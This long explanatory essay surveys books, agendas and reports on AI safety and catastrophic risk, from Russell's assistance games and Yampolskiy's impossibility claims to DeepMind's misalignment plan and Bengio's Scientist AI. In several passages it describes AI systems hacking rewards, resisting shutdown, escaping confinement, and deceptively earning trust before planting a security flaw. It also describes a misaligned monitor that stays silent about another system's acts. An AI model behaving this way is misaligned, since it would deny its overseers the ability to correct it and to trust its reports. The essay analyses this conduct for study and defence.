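| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | A self-taught theorist and a former software engineer | The whole subject | Low |

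Machine learning practitioners (Russell, Tegmark, Yampolskiy and Hutter's team) wrote four of the nine books. Yampolskiy is the least clear case, because his doctoral work was in security and his writing on safety is mostly survey and argument. But the table also gives the critics some support, because the only book full of theorems is mainly about something other than catastrophe, and the books that focus on catastrophe mostly argue in prose.

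### Stuart Russell's case against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote the standard university textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. He also did early work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their actions. In *Human Compatible*, he criticizes an approach that generations of students learned from his textbook.

Russell calls this approach the standard model: engineers give a machine an objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve it. This works in chess, where the rules define winning, but much less well outside the laboratory, because people can rarely write down everything they care about. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay restating the book's argument, he warns that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed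 objective would seek power and resist interference to make sure of achieving it.

Russell's main present-day example is social media. An algorithm that maximizes clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thinks this may be contributing to polarization. His source for the manipulation is a magazine article he co-wrote, so the example works better as an illustration of the problem than as proof that it is happening.

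Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

He intends these principles as guidance for the people who design machines, not as rules to program in. The second is the most unusual, and an invented example shows why it matters. A robot finds an old box while clearing out a garage. It estimates an 80% chance that the owner wants the box gone, in which case throwing it out would gain 10 points, and a 20% chance that the box contains keepsakes, in which case throwing it out would lose 30. The expected value of throwing it out is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 points. If the robot can never learn more, it should throw the box out, just as it would if it knew that doing so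 was worth exactly 2 points.

Now suppose the robot can ask the owner, but interrupting the owner subtracts 1 point. It will throw the box out only if the owner agrees, so the expected value of asking is 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7 points. A robot that treated "2 points" as certain would have no reason to ask. This is why Russell says uncertainty about the objective matters only when people can give the machine more evidence about what they want.

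Researchers have made the idea more precise with assistance games. In the simplest version, a person and a robot share one payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible payoff and updates these as it watches the person, who may change their behaviour to teach it. Under certain assumptions about the robot's starting beliefs, the person can expect to be no worse off with the robot than without it. The robot also has an incentive to let the person switch it off and will generally avoid disturbing things whose value it does not know.

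The assumptions about starting beliefs are important because if a robot gives zero probability to what its owner really wants, no amount of evidence will raise that probability. Russell also lists problems that the theory leaves open, such as what a machine should do when people want different things, or when someone wants to hurt others. Because human preferences can change, a machine might find it easier to change what people want than to provide it. Even if researchers solved all of this, criminals could still build machines of the old kind. Russell compares enforcement to the fight against malicious software, which has not gone well.

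The philosopher David Leslie, reviewing *Human Compatible* for *Nature*, praised its discussion of the misuse of AI but found its account of intelligence inconsistent and was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about the book in the *New York Times*, both objected to Russell's example of a machine that suffocates humanity while making the oceans less acidic. Mitchell argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgment. General intelligence may require knowing what people value, but a system can predict that people will object to something without having an objective that gives their objections any weight.

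### Roman Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

Russell thinks that engineers could build a controllable superintelligence if they changed their approach, but Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thinks that nobody can. Yampolskiy makes his case for a wide audience mainly in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (Routledge), which has chapters on unpredictability, unverifiability and uncontrollability, and later chapters on accidents, personhood and consciousness.

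*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives a longer academic version of the argument. Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He is concerned with the hardest case, a machine far more intelligent than people that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

He distinguishes four kinds of control using a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it looks for somewhere safe to stop, such as the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that exercise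 would do them good.

Yampolskiy sees no good option among these. If people have the final word, they may order something dangerous, but if the machine can overrule them, they are no longer in control. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety". Complete obedience and complete safety do conflict, but this is also true of much simpler machines. An elevator is built not to move with its doors open, even if a passenger presses the button, yet people still control elevators because they chose that limit and can change it. It is harder to know whether people could still change the limits on a machine much smarter than they are.

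Yampolskiy also writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem doesn't belong to a class of unsolvable problems before spending years on it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. This is a fair complaint about researchers who assume success. But he found no rigorous proof that control is impossible either, and he quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who argued that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. By the time his 2024 book appeared, Yampolskiy was making a much stronger claim. In the publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, he says of a safe design for superintelligence that "no such design is possible". The absence of a proof that control can work doesn't establish that claim.

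Yampolskiy's standard for success is also very high. In 2020 he wrote that there is no such thing as partial safety from existential risks, but in the announcement he says that researchers can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, even if they never reach 100%. The second position is more useful and close to Hendrycks's aim of making the risk negligible. In 2024 Yampolskiy said that AI was 99.9% likely to eliminate humanity within a century. His arguments about control don't support a figure like that, since he accepts in his paper that losing control would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

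### Can mathematics rule out control?

Other researchers have looked for an impossibility proof in computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. Yampolskiy has helped to compile such results, which usually rely on Rice's theorem. By this theorem, no single method can correctly decide for every possible program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for every program or for none.

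To see why, suppose somebody has written a perfect checker, which reads any AI program and reports whether it will always behave acceptably. An opponent could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the checker reports that it is safe and behaves acceptably if not. The checker gets this program wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept this result but deny that it makes safe AI impossible. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers can instead start from components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof.

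The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) gives the example of an ordinary neural network, which does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and in principle somebody could check them all. But even a black-and-white picture 28 pixels square has about 10^236 possible versions, far too many to check in practice. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs with a "judge" program, which inspects each one and replaces any that is unacceptable with a harmless default.

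The filter shifts most of the difficulty to the judge, which would need a correct and complete account of acceptable behaviour, something Russell thinks people can't write down. The guarantee can also fail when developers run a model in a loop to make an agent that acts over many steps, because the loop may never end and the judge may never get a final output to inspect. The proposed remedy is to force every system to stop after a limited number of steps. Its inventors admit this would only make it possible to check whether a system is aligned, not make the system aligned.

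Matthew Fox, a physicist, raises a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), aimed at an earlier impossibility result by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. Rice's theorem covers only what function a program computes, so it doesn't automatically apply to properties that depend on how the program computes it. Fox thinks moral behaviour may be one of these properties. He describes a driverless bus full of schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose a path. A program that reached the right decision after a minute would compute the same function as one that reached it in time, but only the faster one could save the children.

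Fox offers this as a conjecture, and the properties he discusses might be undecidable for some other reason. He also quotes Russell's remark that the task is fortunately not to work out how to control an intelligent machine we have simply been given. People can choose what they build, but modern developers train networks whose inner workings they don't understand, which leaves them closer to the situation in the theorem than they need to be.

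Yampolskiy also edited *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), a collection of chapters by computer scientists and other writers. He and Duettmann edited *Artificial Superintelligence*, which reprints a journal's special issue on how the people and organisations developing AI could coordinate to make superintelligence safe. They treat coordination as a supplement to technical research on building safe systems, so most of that volume counts as strategy rather than technical research.

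### Marcus Hutter's textbook

*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is the most mathematical of the nine works and runs to 516 pages. Its main subject is AIXI, the idealised agent that Shane Legg studied for his doctorate under Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Each explanation is a program, and a program of *n* bits gets a starting weight of 2^−*n*, so one that is 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI drops the explanations that its observations contradict and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain.

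Hutter and colleagues teach approximations that real computers can run, with algorithms for readers to implement and experimental results for comparison. One method, context tree weighting, efficiently combines many possible predictors. Another, Monte Carlo tree search, estimates a plan's value by sampling some of its possible futures. The LessWrong post *New intro textbook on AIXI* called the book a welcome introduction, gentler than Hutter's dense earlier book, but said it probably would not contain new results.

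Hutter lists artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety among the keywords on his page for *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The book ends with a philosophical discussion of whether people can build superintelligent agents, whether they inevitably will, and what might follow. It is a technical book that covers the danger, so counting all 516 pages as research on catastrophe would be misleading.

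But the mathematics does bear on Russell's argument, because AIXI is an unusually pure example of his standard model. It ranks actions only by expected reward, so it would seize the device that delivers its reward if that brought more reward than doing its job. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Hutter and Tom Everitt say that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape, but that designers have the advantage of choosing its goals.

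### The AI Safety Atlas

Grey, Segerie and colleagues wrote *AI Safety Atlas* (2024), a free online textbook, for the French Center for AI Safety, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. They divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which arise when AI interacts with other complex systems. Most of the nine chapters deal with possible solutions. Separate chapters cover evaluations, specifying objectives, goal misgeneralization, supervising systems that are smarter than people, and interpretability.

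The team describes its members' backgrounds in a funding application on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations. Markov Grey, the main author, worked in software development and cybersecurity and wrote scripts for educational videos about AI safety. Charbel-Raphael Segerie directs the center and has taught technical courses. Jeanne Salle teaches AI safety at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and Charles Martinet works on policy. The team's two advisers have stronger research credentials. Vincent Corruble is a professor at Sorbonne University, and Fabien Roger is a researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

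The applicants describe the Atlas as a literature review of more than 600 pages and say over 400 students use it, including about 100 a year in university courses at ENS Ulm and Saclay. They were asking for money, so they had a reason to present these numbers favourably. They consider Hendrycks's textbook stronger on safety engineering and complex systems, and say theirs goes deeper into particular technical problems. The Atlas is good evidence that there is enough technical research on catastrophic risk to fill a textbook, but weaker evidence about who did that research, because it mostly explains other people's work.

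### The books that made the subject famous

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did much to give AI safety its reputation as a branch of philosophy. The Center for AI Safety's *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* says the book "launched modern AI safety concerns". The book combines Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence with his claim that a machine much more intelligent than people could gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone could stop it.

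In one of Bostrom's examples, which recalls Wiener's war-game machine, an AI system told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. He divides possible safeguards into those that limit what a machine can do, such as confining it, and those that shape its goals. He regards confinement as temporary, because a sufficiently intelligent machine might find a way out. He tested none of these ideas on a working system, and most of them could not have been tested on any system that existed in 2014.

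In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues that highly competent machines with the wrong goals would be dangerous even without malice. The title refers to life that could redesign both its body and its mind, whereas bacteria cannot redesign themselves within a lifetime and people can learn new skills but do little to redesign their bodies. Tegmark describes a range of futures with Life 3.0, some utopian and some in which humanity dies out. He counts as a machine learning practitioner because his papers include work on why neural networks learn so well and on using them to discover formulas in physics.

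In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares AI with other threats to humanity's future. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He attributes more than half of that risk to AI that does not share human values, at about 1 in 10, compared with about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord presents these numbers as his own rough judgments.

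Brian Christian wrote *The Alignment Problem* after interviewing many of the researchers involved. He begins with present-day failures, including COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. He then covers machines that learn from reward and, finally, machines that learn from people. This last part also discusses existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. Christian presents unfair predictions and the feared failures of future machines as related cases of systems that don't do what people meant. Of the nine works, his best fits the broad definition of AI safety.

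### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most alarming of these books, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Neither has a conventional research record in machine learning, though Soares worked as a software engineer before he joined the institute.

In his review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler divides their argument into three claims about a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods: it would end up with goals its makers did not intend, it could best achieve those goals without thriving humans around, and it would be capable enough to get its way, so everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict when someone will build such a machine or exactly how it would win.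 They compare this to playing chess against a strong program, where a person can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

They support the claim about unintended goals partly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked nutritious food, which explains our taste for fat and sugar, but nobody could easily have predicted from this that people would want their fat and sugar frozen. Similarly, they argue, training pushes an AI system in a general direction without determining what it will pursue in new conditions.

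Yampolskiy believes control is impossible, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could solve alignment through trial and error, as it solved flight, if it could survive its mistakes. They worry about the gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it is strong enough. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work on the first try after it. They propose an international treaty to restrict superintelligence research and monitor the most powerful chips.

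Much depends on how wide the gap is. If AI systems improve gradually, engineers can learn from smaller failures in systems almost as capable as the dangerous ones, and could practise detecting a misaligned system and switching it off early. Adler answers that the shutdown plan would still have to work the first time it mattered. That is true, but a plan that has worked a hundred times on slightly weaker systems is better than an untested one. How much better depends on whether the last increase in ability also lets a system recognise and defeat the plan, which nobody can yet settle by experiment.

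Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, liked the book and learned from it, though he doesn't share its authors' certainty. He thinks even a 1% or 2% chance of everyone dying would be far too high. A reader who gave each of the three claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the risk at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, if somebody built such a machine. So the authors could be much too confident and still be right that the danger is serious. But a reader who thinks one of the claims is extremely unlikely would get a much lower figure.

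Few of the prominent reviewers were machine learning researchers, and Adler's experience is mainly in safety and security. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded a machine learning company and sold it to Uber, wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that things are worrying but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". He found the book thoughtful and entertaining but deeply flawed. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, complained in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims". Clara Collier wrote in *Asterisk* that they had not fully explained their premises.

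This book was written for the general public and relies heavily on analogies, so critics who regard AI safety as mostly thought experiments can fairly cite it, though it is not typical of the technical research.

### Safety books that do not start from catastrophe

An author's profession does not reliably predict whether a book will focus on catastrophe. Travis LaCroix's *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) is a philosophical introduction to alignment that links it to bias, fairness and transparency. It covers superintelligence and the control problem only in an appendix.

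Several technical books on safety are also mainly about ordinary failures. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), Kush Varshney, a machine learning researcher at IBM, defines safety as reducing the risk and uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Some of that uncertainty is chance, such as whether a borrower will lose their job, but some comes from having too little data, for example on a certain group of borrowers, and developers can reduce that part by collecting more. His definition does not require the harm to be enormous, and the book covers fairness, explanations and robustness in areas such as lending and medicine.

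In *Machine Learning Safety* (2023), Xiaowei Huang, Gaojie Jin and Wenjie Ruan explain how attackers can fool models, poison their training data, copy them or extract private information from them. They also cover verification, which proves mathematically that a model has some property. A verifier might prove that no change below a certain size to a photograph of a stop sign will make a classifier mistake it for something else. Such a proof is a stronger guarantee than any number of successful tests, but it applies only to that photograph and that kind of change.

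*Algorithms for Validation*, by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, is about finding out how a system might fail before anyone relies on it. Kochenderfer helped develop a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where failures are rare and extremely serious. If a system fails once in a million simulated flights, engineers would need about ten million flights to see ten failures. They can instead simulate unusually bad conditions, so that failures are common, then give each failure a smaller weight to reflect how unlikely those conditions are in normal flight.

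These methods could help people who worry about catastrophe, but only with a realistic simulator and a clear description of failure. Aircraft engineers can describe a collision precisely and have good models of how planes move, whereas nobody has a comparable simulator for a society losing control of its AI systems.

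## What do the long technical agendas and reports cover?

Machine learning researchers usually set out their plans in agendas, which list open problems and suggest ways to solve them, or in surveys, which organise other people's published research. They rarely write books about work in progress. Most agendas and surveys first appear as preprints, so they reach readers quickly and researchers can revise them.

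Speed matters because the research dates quickly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call their 108-page plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, exploratory for this reason. Jiaming Ji and colleagues write that their survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), needs continual review and updating. Agendas also help recruit people, since a student can pick a listed problem and start work on it.

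### Two early agendas

The best-known early agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is about accidents and mostly avoids the topic of catastrophe. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of an AI system, and notes that people often call the effort to reduce this risk "AI safety". By that standard, AI safety covers a robot that knocks over a vase but not a terrorist's use of a system that works as designed, even if the attack kills many people.

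All six authors were machine learning researchers. Three worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, and the others were at Stanford and Berkeley. Their 29-page paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to introduce five problems:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision. This is a result of reward misspecification.
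- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw out a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask somebody about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try different ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it meets conditions unlike those in its training, such as an office pet, which it tries to wash with soap.

The side-effects problem shows how difficult a simple request can be. Designers could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but it would then try to stop people from changing things. They could instead compare the results of its actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for example if the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

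Another idea is to penalise the robot for having influence. One measure of influence, called empowerment, is the amount of information that the robot's possible actions could carry about the future state of the world. A choice between pressing a button and leaving it alone gives the robot at most one bit of empowerment, whether the button controls a desk lamp or the electricity supply of a million homes. Penalising empowerment could also encourage a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

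Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent machines often led to needless speculation, but they expected their research to help with both short-term and long-term risks. Anyone who counts their paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", as technical work on catastrophe relies on that expectation. The expectation is reasonable, since a powerful system could exploit a badly chosen reward just as a cleaning robot could. But a method that works for the robot may fail for a system that understands the method and can work around it.

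Later researchers also questioned how well the framework fits ordinary accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases to find aspects that existing frameworks don't adequately address.

Five years after the original agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The main text of the 2021 paper is only about 13 pages long and covers four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety".

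The discussion of robustness is about rare events, some of them mundane. A self-driving car should stop at a stop sign, but not at one printed on somebody's shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Monitoring includes looking for abilities that a model's designers don't know about. As a precedent, some digital organisms (simple programs that evolve in a simulation) evolved to detect when researchers were testing them and "play dead", then behaved differently afterwards.

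Systemic safety is about the people and institutions around an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings still brought humanity close to disaster. They therefore suggest using machine learning to defend computers against attack and to give leaders better forecasts in a crisis. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that this gives safety a wider scope than it had in the 2016 agenda. Systemic safety also covers malicious use, which the focus on accidents had left out.

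Catastrophe has a larger place here too, because the paper's definition of safety research emphasises long-term and long-tail risks. It argues that regulators usually act after a disaster, when they can at best prevent another. But the paper also recommends research on recommender systems that serve people's wellbeing instead of keeping them clicking, which a definition limited to catastrophe would exclude.

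Both agendas are preprints with authors who worked at companies that develop AI. Hendrycks also had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic AI risk. These interests may have affected which problems the authors chose, but readers can judge whether a problem is real, and the authors don't claim to have solved the problems they list.

### Google DeepMind's plan for severe harm

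Shah and colleagues focus much more on catastrophe. Nearly all of the 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had written three pages on the danger in his 2008 doctoral dissertation. They plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define here as a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave new risks from superintelligence to later work.

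The plan is about "severe harm", meaning an incident serious enough to significantly harm humanity. It deliberately sets no exact threshold. Human extinction clearly qualifies, but a fatal crash by a self-driving car doesn't, because human drivers regularly cause such crashes. The plan leaves the cases in between for society to decide.

Shah and colleagues limit their plan to severe harm because it needs a different method. Developers can deal with most risks by releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. That doesn't work if the first accident is intolerable. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation before the first test. But precautions based on little evidence may turn out to be useless or even harmful. Shah and colleagues say that other risks are important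 too, so they are limiting the scope of their plan, not defining AI safety.

They sort harms into four areas by what drives them:

| Area | What happens | Covered in the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | No |
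| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or systems cause harm together, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | No |

The word "knowingly" has an unusual meaning here. A system "knows" about a cause of harm if that cause is in its training or internal workings and the system could in principle predict it. If a loan program rejects more minority applicants because part of it responds to race, that counts as misalignment. If a chatbot tells a joke about death to somebody who hasn't mentioned being at a funeral, that is a mistake. These categories cover much more than catastrophe, but the plan applies them only to severe harm.

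Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and staged releases, can make severe ones very unlikely. They leave out structural risks because addressing these often requires new laws or institutions. The second omission is large because structural risks include the AI race, which has its own category in Hendrycks's textbook and which a single company's technical plan can do little about.

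To prevent misuse, developers first work out how an attacker might cause severe harm, then run dangerous-capability evaluations to see whether the model could help. If it could, they train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, restrict who has access and protect the model from theft. A separate team then tries to get past these defenses. Because a real attacker might have much more time, the developers may give this team an advantage, such as full knowledge of how the defenses work.

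The plan for misalignment has two lines of defense. The first is to train a system that has the right goals. This would involve using AI to help people judge the system's work, as in the debate method, and training the system on the kinds of cases where it is most likely to behave badly.

Developers design the second line of defense on the assumption that the first has failed. They limit what the system can reach and check what it does, as a company might with an employee who could be a spy. A monitor that uses little compute reviews everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

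Shah and colleagues are most worried about deceptive alignment. In one of their examples, developers reward a coding system each time they use one of its changes. The system learns to get its changes accepted rather than to write good code, and takes shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more access and check it less. It then adds a security flaw that lets it install its own code without review. A badly chosen reward and goal misgeneralization together cause the company to lose control of part of its software.

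Shared blind spots would weaken this arrangement. If each of the two lines of defense misses 10% of dangerous acts, 1% will get past both if they fail independently, but as many as 10% could if they miss the same acts. Shah and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which a misaligned AI monitor might choose not to report what another system has done.

Google has an obvious commercial interest in a plan that lets it keep building AI. The plan favours safeguards that developers can easily add to current methods, and it spends several pages on the benefits of AGI. It notes that never building AGI would avoid the harms, but rejects this because it would give up the benefits. It also has a separate reason for preferring methods that are ready to use, since it considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. The plan is a preprint and describes itself as a roadmap with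 many open problems, so it is not proof that Google can build AGI safely.

### How companies set thresholds

Even if society is the right judge of which harms are severe, a company deciding whether to release a model needs a more definite answer, so it usually sets a threshold for what the model can do. Google DeepMind researchers identify a way someone could cause severe harm, estimate how capable a model would have to be to make this possible, and match that capability to a test score. A model that reaches the score needs stronger safeguards.

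The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could worsen existing routes to such harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create unprecedented ones.

OpenAI's threshold is far below existential risk. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would meet it, but the Future of Life Institute would classify the attack as a non-existential catastrophe. Two organisations can therefore both say they are working to prevent catastrophe and mean events that differ in size by a factor of a million or more.

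Anthropic has two thresholds for how much a model can help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

That result also shows how quickly an agenda can become outdated. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that early evidence suggested existing models did not meaningfully help people cause severe harm. They described an "inability" argument, in which developers show that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and warned that this kind of argument might soon stop working for misalignment. Anthropic could no longer rely on that argument for the kind of misuse that CB-1 covers, so it had to depend on safeguards.

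Saying that a model has crossed a threshold is a judgment about what somebody could do with it if the safeguards failed. It doesn't mean that the model has hurt anybody or that a disaster is likely. The developer generally writes the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results, and a strict reading may delay a product it wants to sell. Publishing the thresholds in advance at least makes it harder to move them unnoticed.

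### Broader surveys

Other long works on safety don't focus on catastrophe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and the British government published it. It covers biological weapons and loss of control, but also scams, unreliable systems, jobs and people's ability to make their own decisions. Its title uses "AI safety" in something close to the broad sense.

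The report's official citation lists more than 90 people. They include Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both warned about extinction, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are much more sceptical. Governments also nominated experts to an advisory panel. This process exposed the text to people who disagree with one another, though it isn't the same as journal review, and governments have interests of their own. Contributors may not share the chair's views on catastrophe.

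The survey by Ji and colleagues is narrower in another way, because it is about alignment. They define this as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and give it four objectives, which are robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). The definition sets no minimum size of harm, so it includes failures that merely give somebody bad advice as well as those that might cause a catastrophe.

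Their survey divides methods into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment trains a system to be aligned, for example with human feedback or with examples unlike those it has already seen. Backward alignment checks whether the training worked and governs the system so that any remaining faults do less damage. In Shah and colleagues' plan, human feedback would count as forward alignment and tests for dangerous behaviour as backward alignment.

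*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same division in a review of techniques proposed to prevent catastrophic risks from highly capable systems, and covers only the forward methods. Its main question is whether different techniques would fail for the same reasons, which determines how much extra protection developers get from combining them.

The preprint of the Ji survey has more than 50 pages of text before the references. The survey has the clearest independent review of any work in this section, because the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2026. Reviewers can check whether a survey describes the research fairly, but their approval doesn't show that the methods it covers will work on more powerful systems.

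### Bengio's Scientist AI

Most of the work described so far tries to make AI agents safer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ask whether developers need to build powerful agents at all. The 13 authors came from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and from universities in Montreal, London and Berkeley. Their preprint is about 47 pages long, excluding references. They argue in the first half that agents could cause a catastrophe, and propose an alternative in the second.

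The argument in the first half starts with self-preservation, which helps with almost any goal. An agent weaker than humanity might cooperate for a while, but it would have less reason to once it could manage without people. The authors compare such agents to an invasive species, because companies design AI to do what humans already do. They admit that the likelihood of catastrophe is very difficult to establish, and they base their case on the precautionary principle, which they take to mean that people should avoid experiments with an unknown probability of catastrophe.

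They then divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only "action" would be to give probabilities.

It would work in these steps:

1. **Collect observations.** The system treats a written claim as evidence that somebody wrote it, and not automatically as true. The writer might be wrong or lying.
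2. **Form theories.** A part called the world model generates several explanations of what caused the observations. It gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data.
3. **Answer questions.** A second part, the inference machine, combines those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.
4. **Check another AI system, if needed.** The Scientist AI considers different reasonable interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the chance that a proposed action would break at least one of them. If the chance is too high, it blocks the action.

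*AI Safety* (2026), a later account of the design, uses the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a hospital's computers and, to use invented numbers, the Scientist AI gives 90% weight to a theory that the patch will work with the hospital's old equipment and 10% to a theory that it won't. The chance of a dangerous failure is 1% under the first theory and 60% under the second. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9%.

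If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 5%, the Scientist AI blocks the patch. A system that used only the most likely theory would report a risk of 1% and let the agent go ahead. Bengio and colleagues want the system to consider several theories because confidence in one good explanation can hide a serious danger.

Even a machine that only makes predictions might influence the world. A forecast that a candidate will win could persuade people to vote for that candidate, and a forecast of a different result might also make that result happen. A system with a hidden goal could choose whichever forecast furthers that goal. The proposed safeguards are to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, to train it on a fixed set of data with no reward for what happens in the world, and to give it no memory from one question to the next.

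Questions that assume something impossible create a subtler problem. The probability of A given B is the probability of both happening divided by the probability of B. If B can't happen, this becomes 0 ÷ 0, and training doesn't favour any answer over another. A hidden agent could exploit this, so the system needs to recognise such questions and refuse to answer them.

The designers of Scientist AI expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its answers would come closer to the one correct probability for each question. But a real system would only approximate that probability, and the strongest guarantees hold only with unlimited computing power. If Scientist AI is guarding another system, they say it must be at least as capable as that system. Its developers would therefore have to keep up with the companies building the most powerful agents.

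People could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The paper acknowledges this and says that preventing it would take laws and security as well as technical safeguards.

Bengio's team has since developed the argument further at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). In it, the team argues that a system trained in the right way can predict what agents will do without becoming one. LawZero calls this a fundamental shift in safe AI development, but it is promoting its own design. The team also says its guarantees don't stop somebody from using the predictor as part of an agent.

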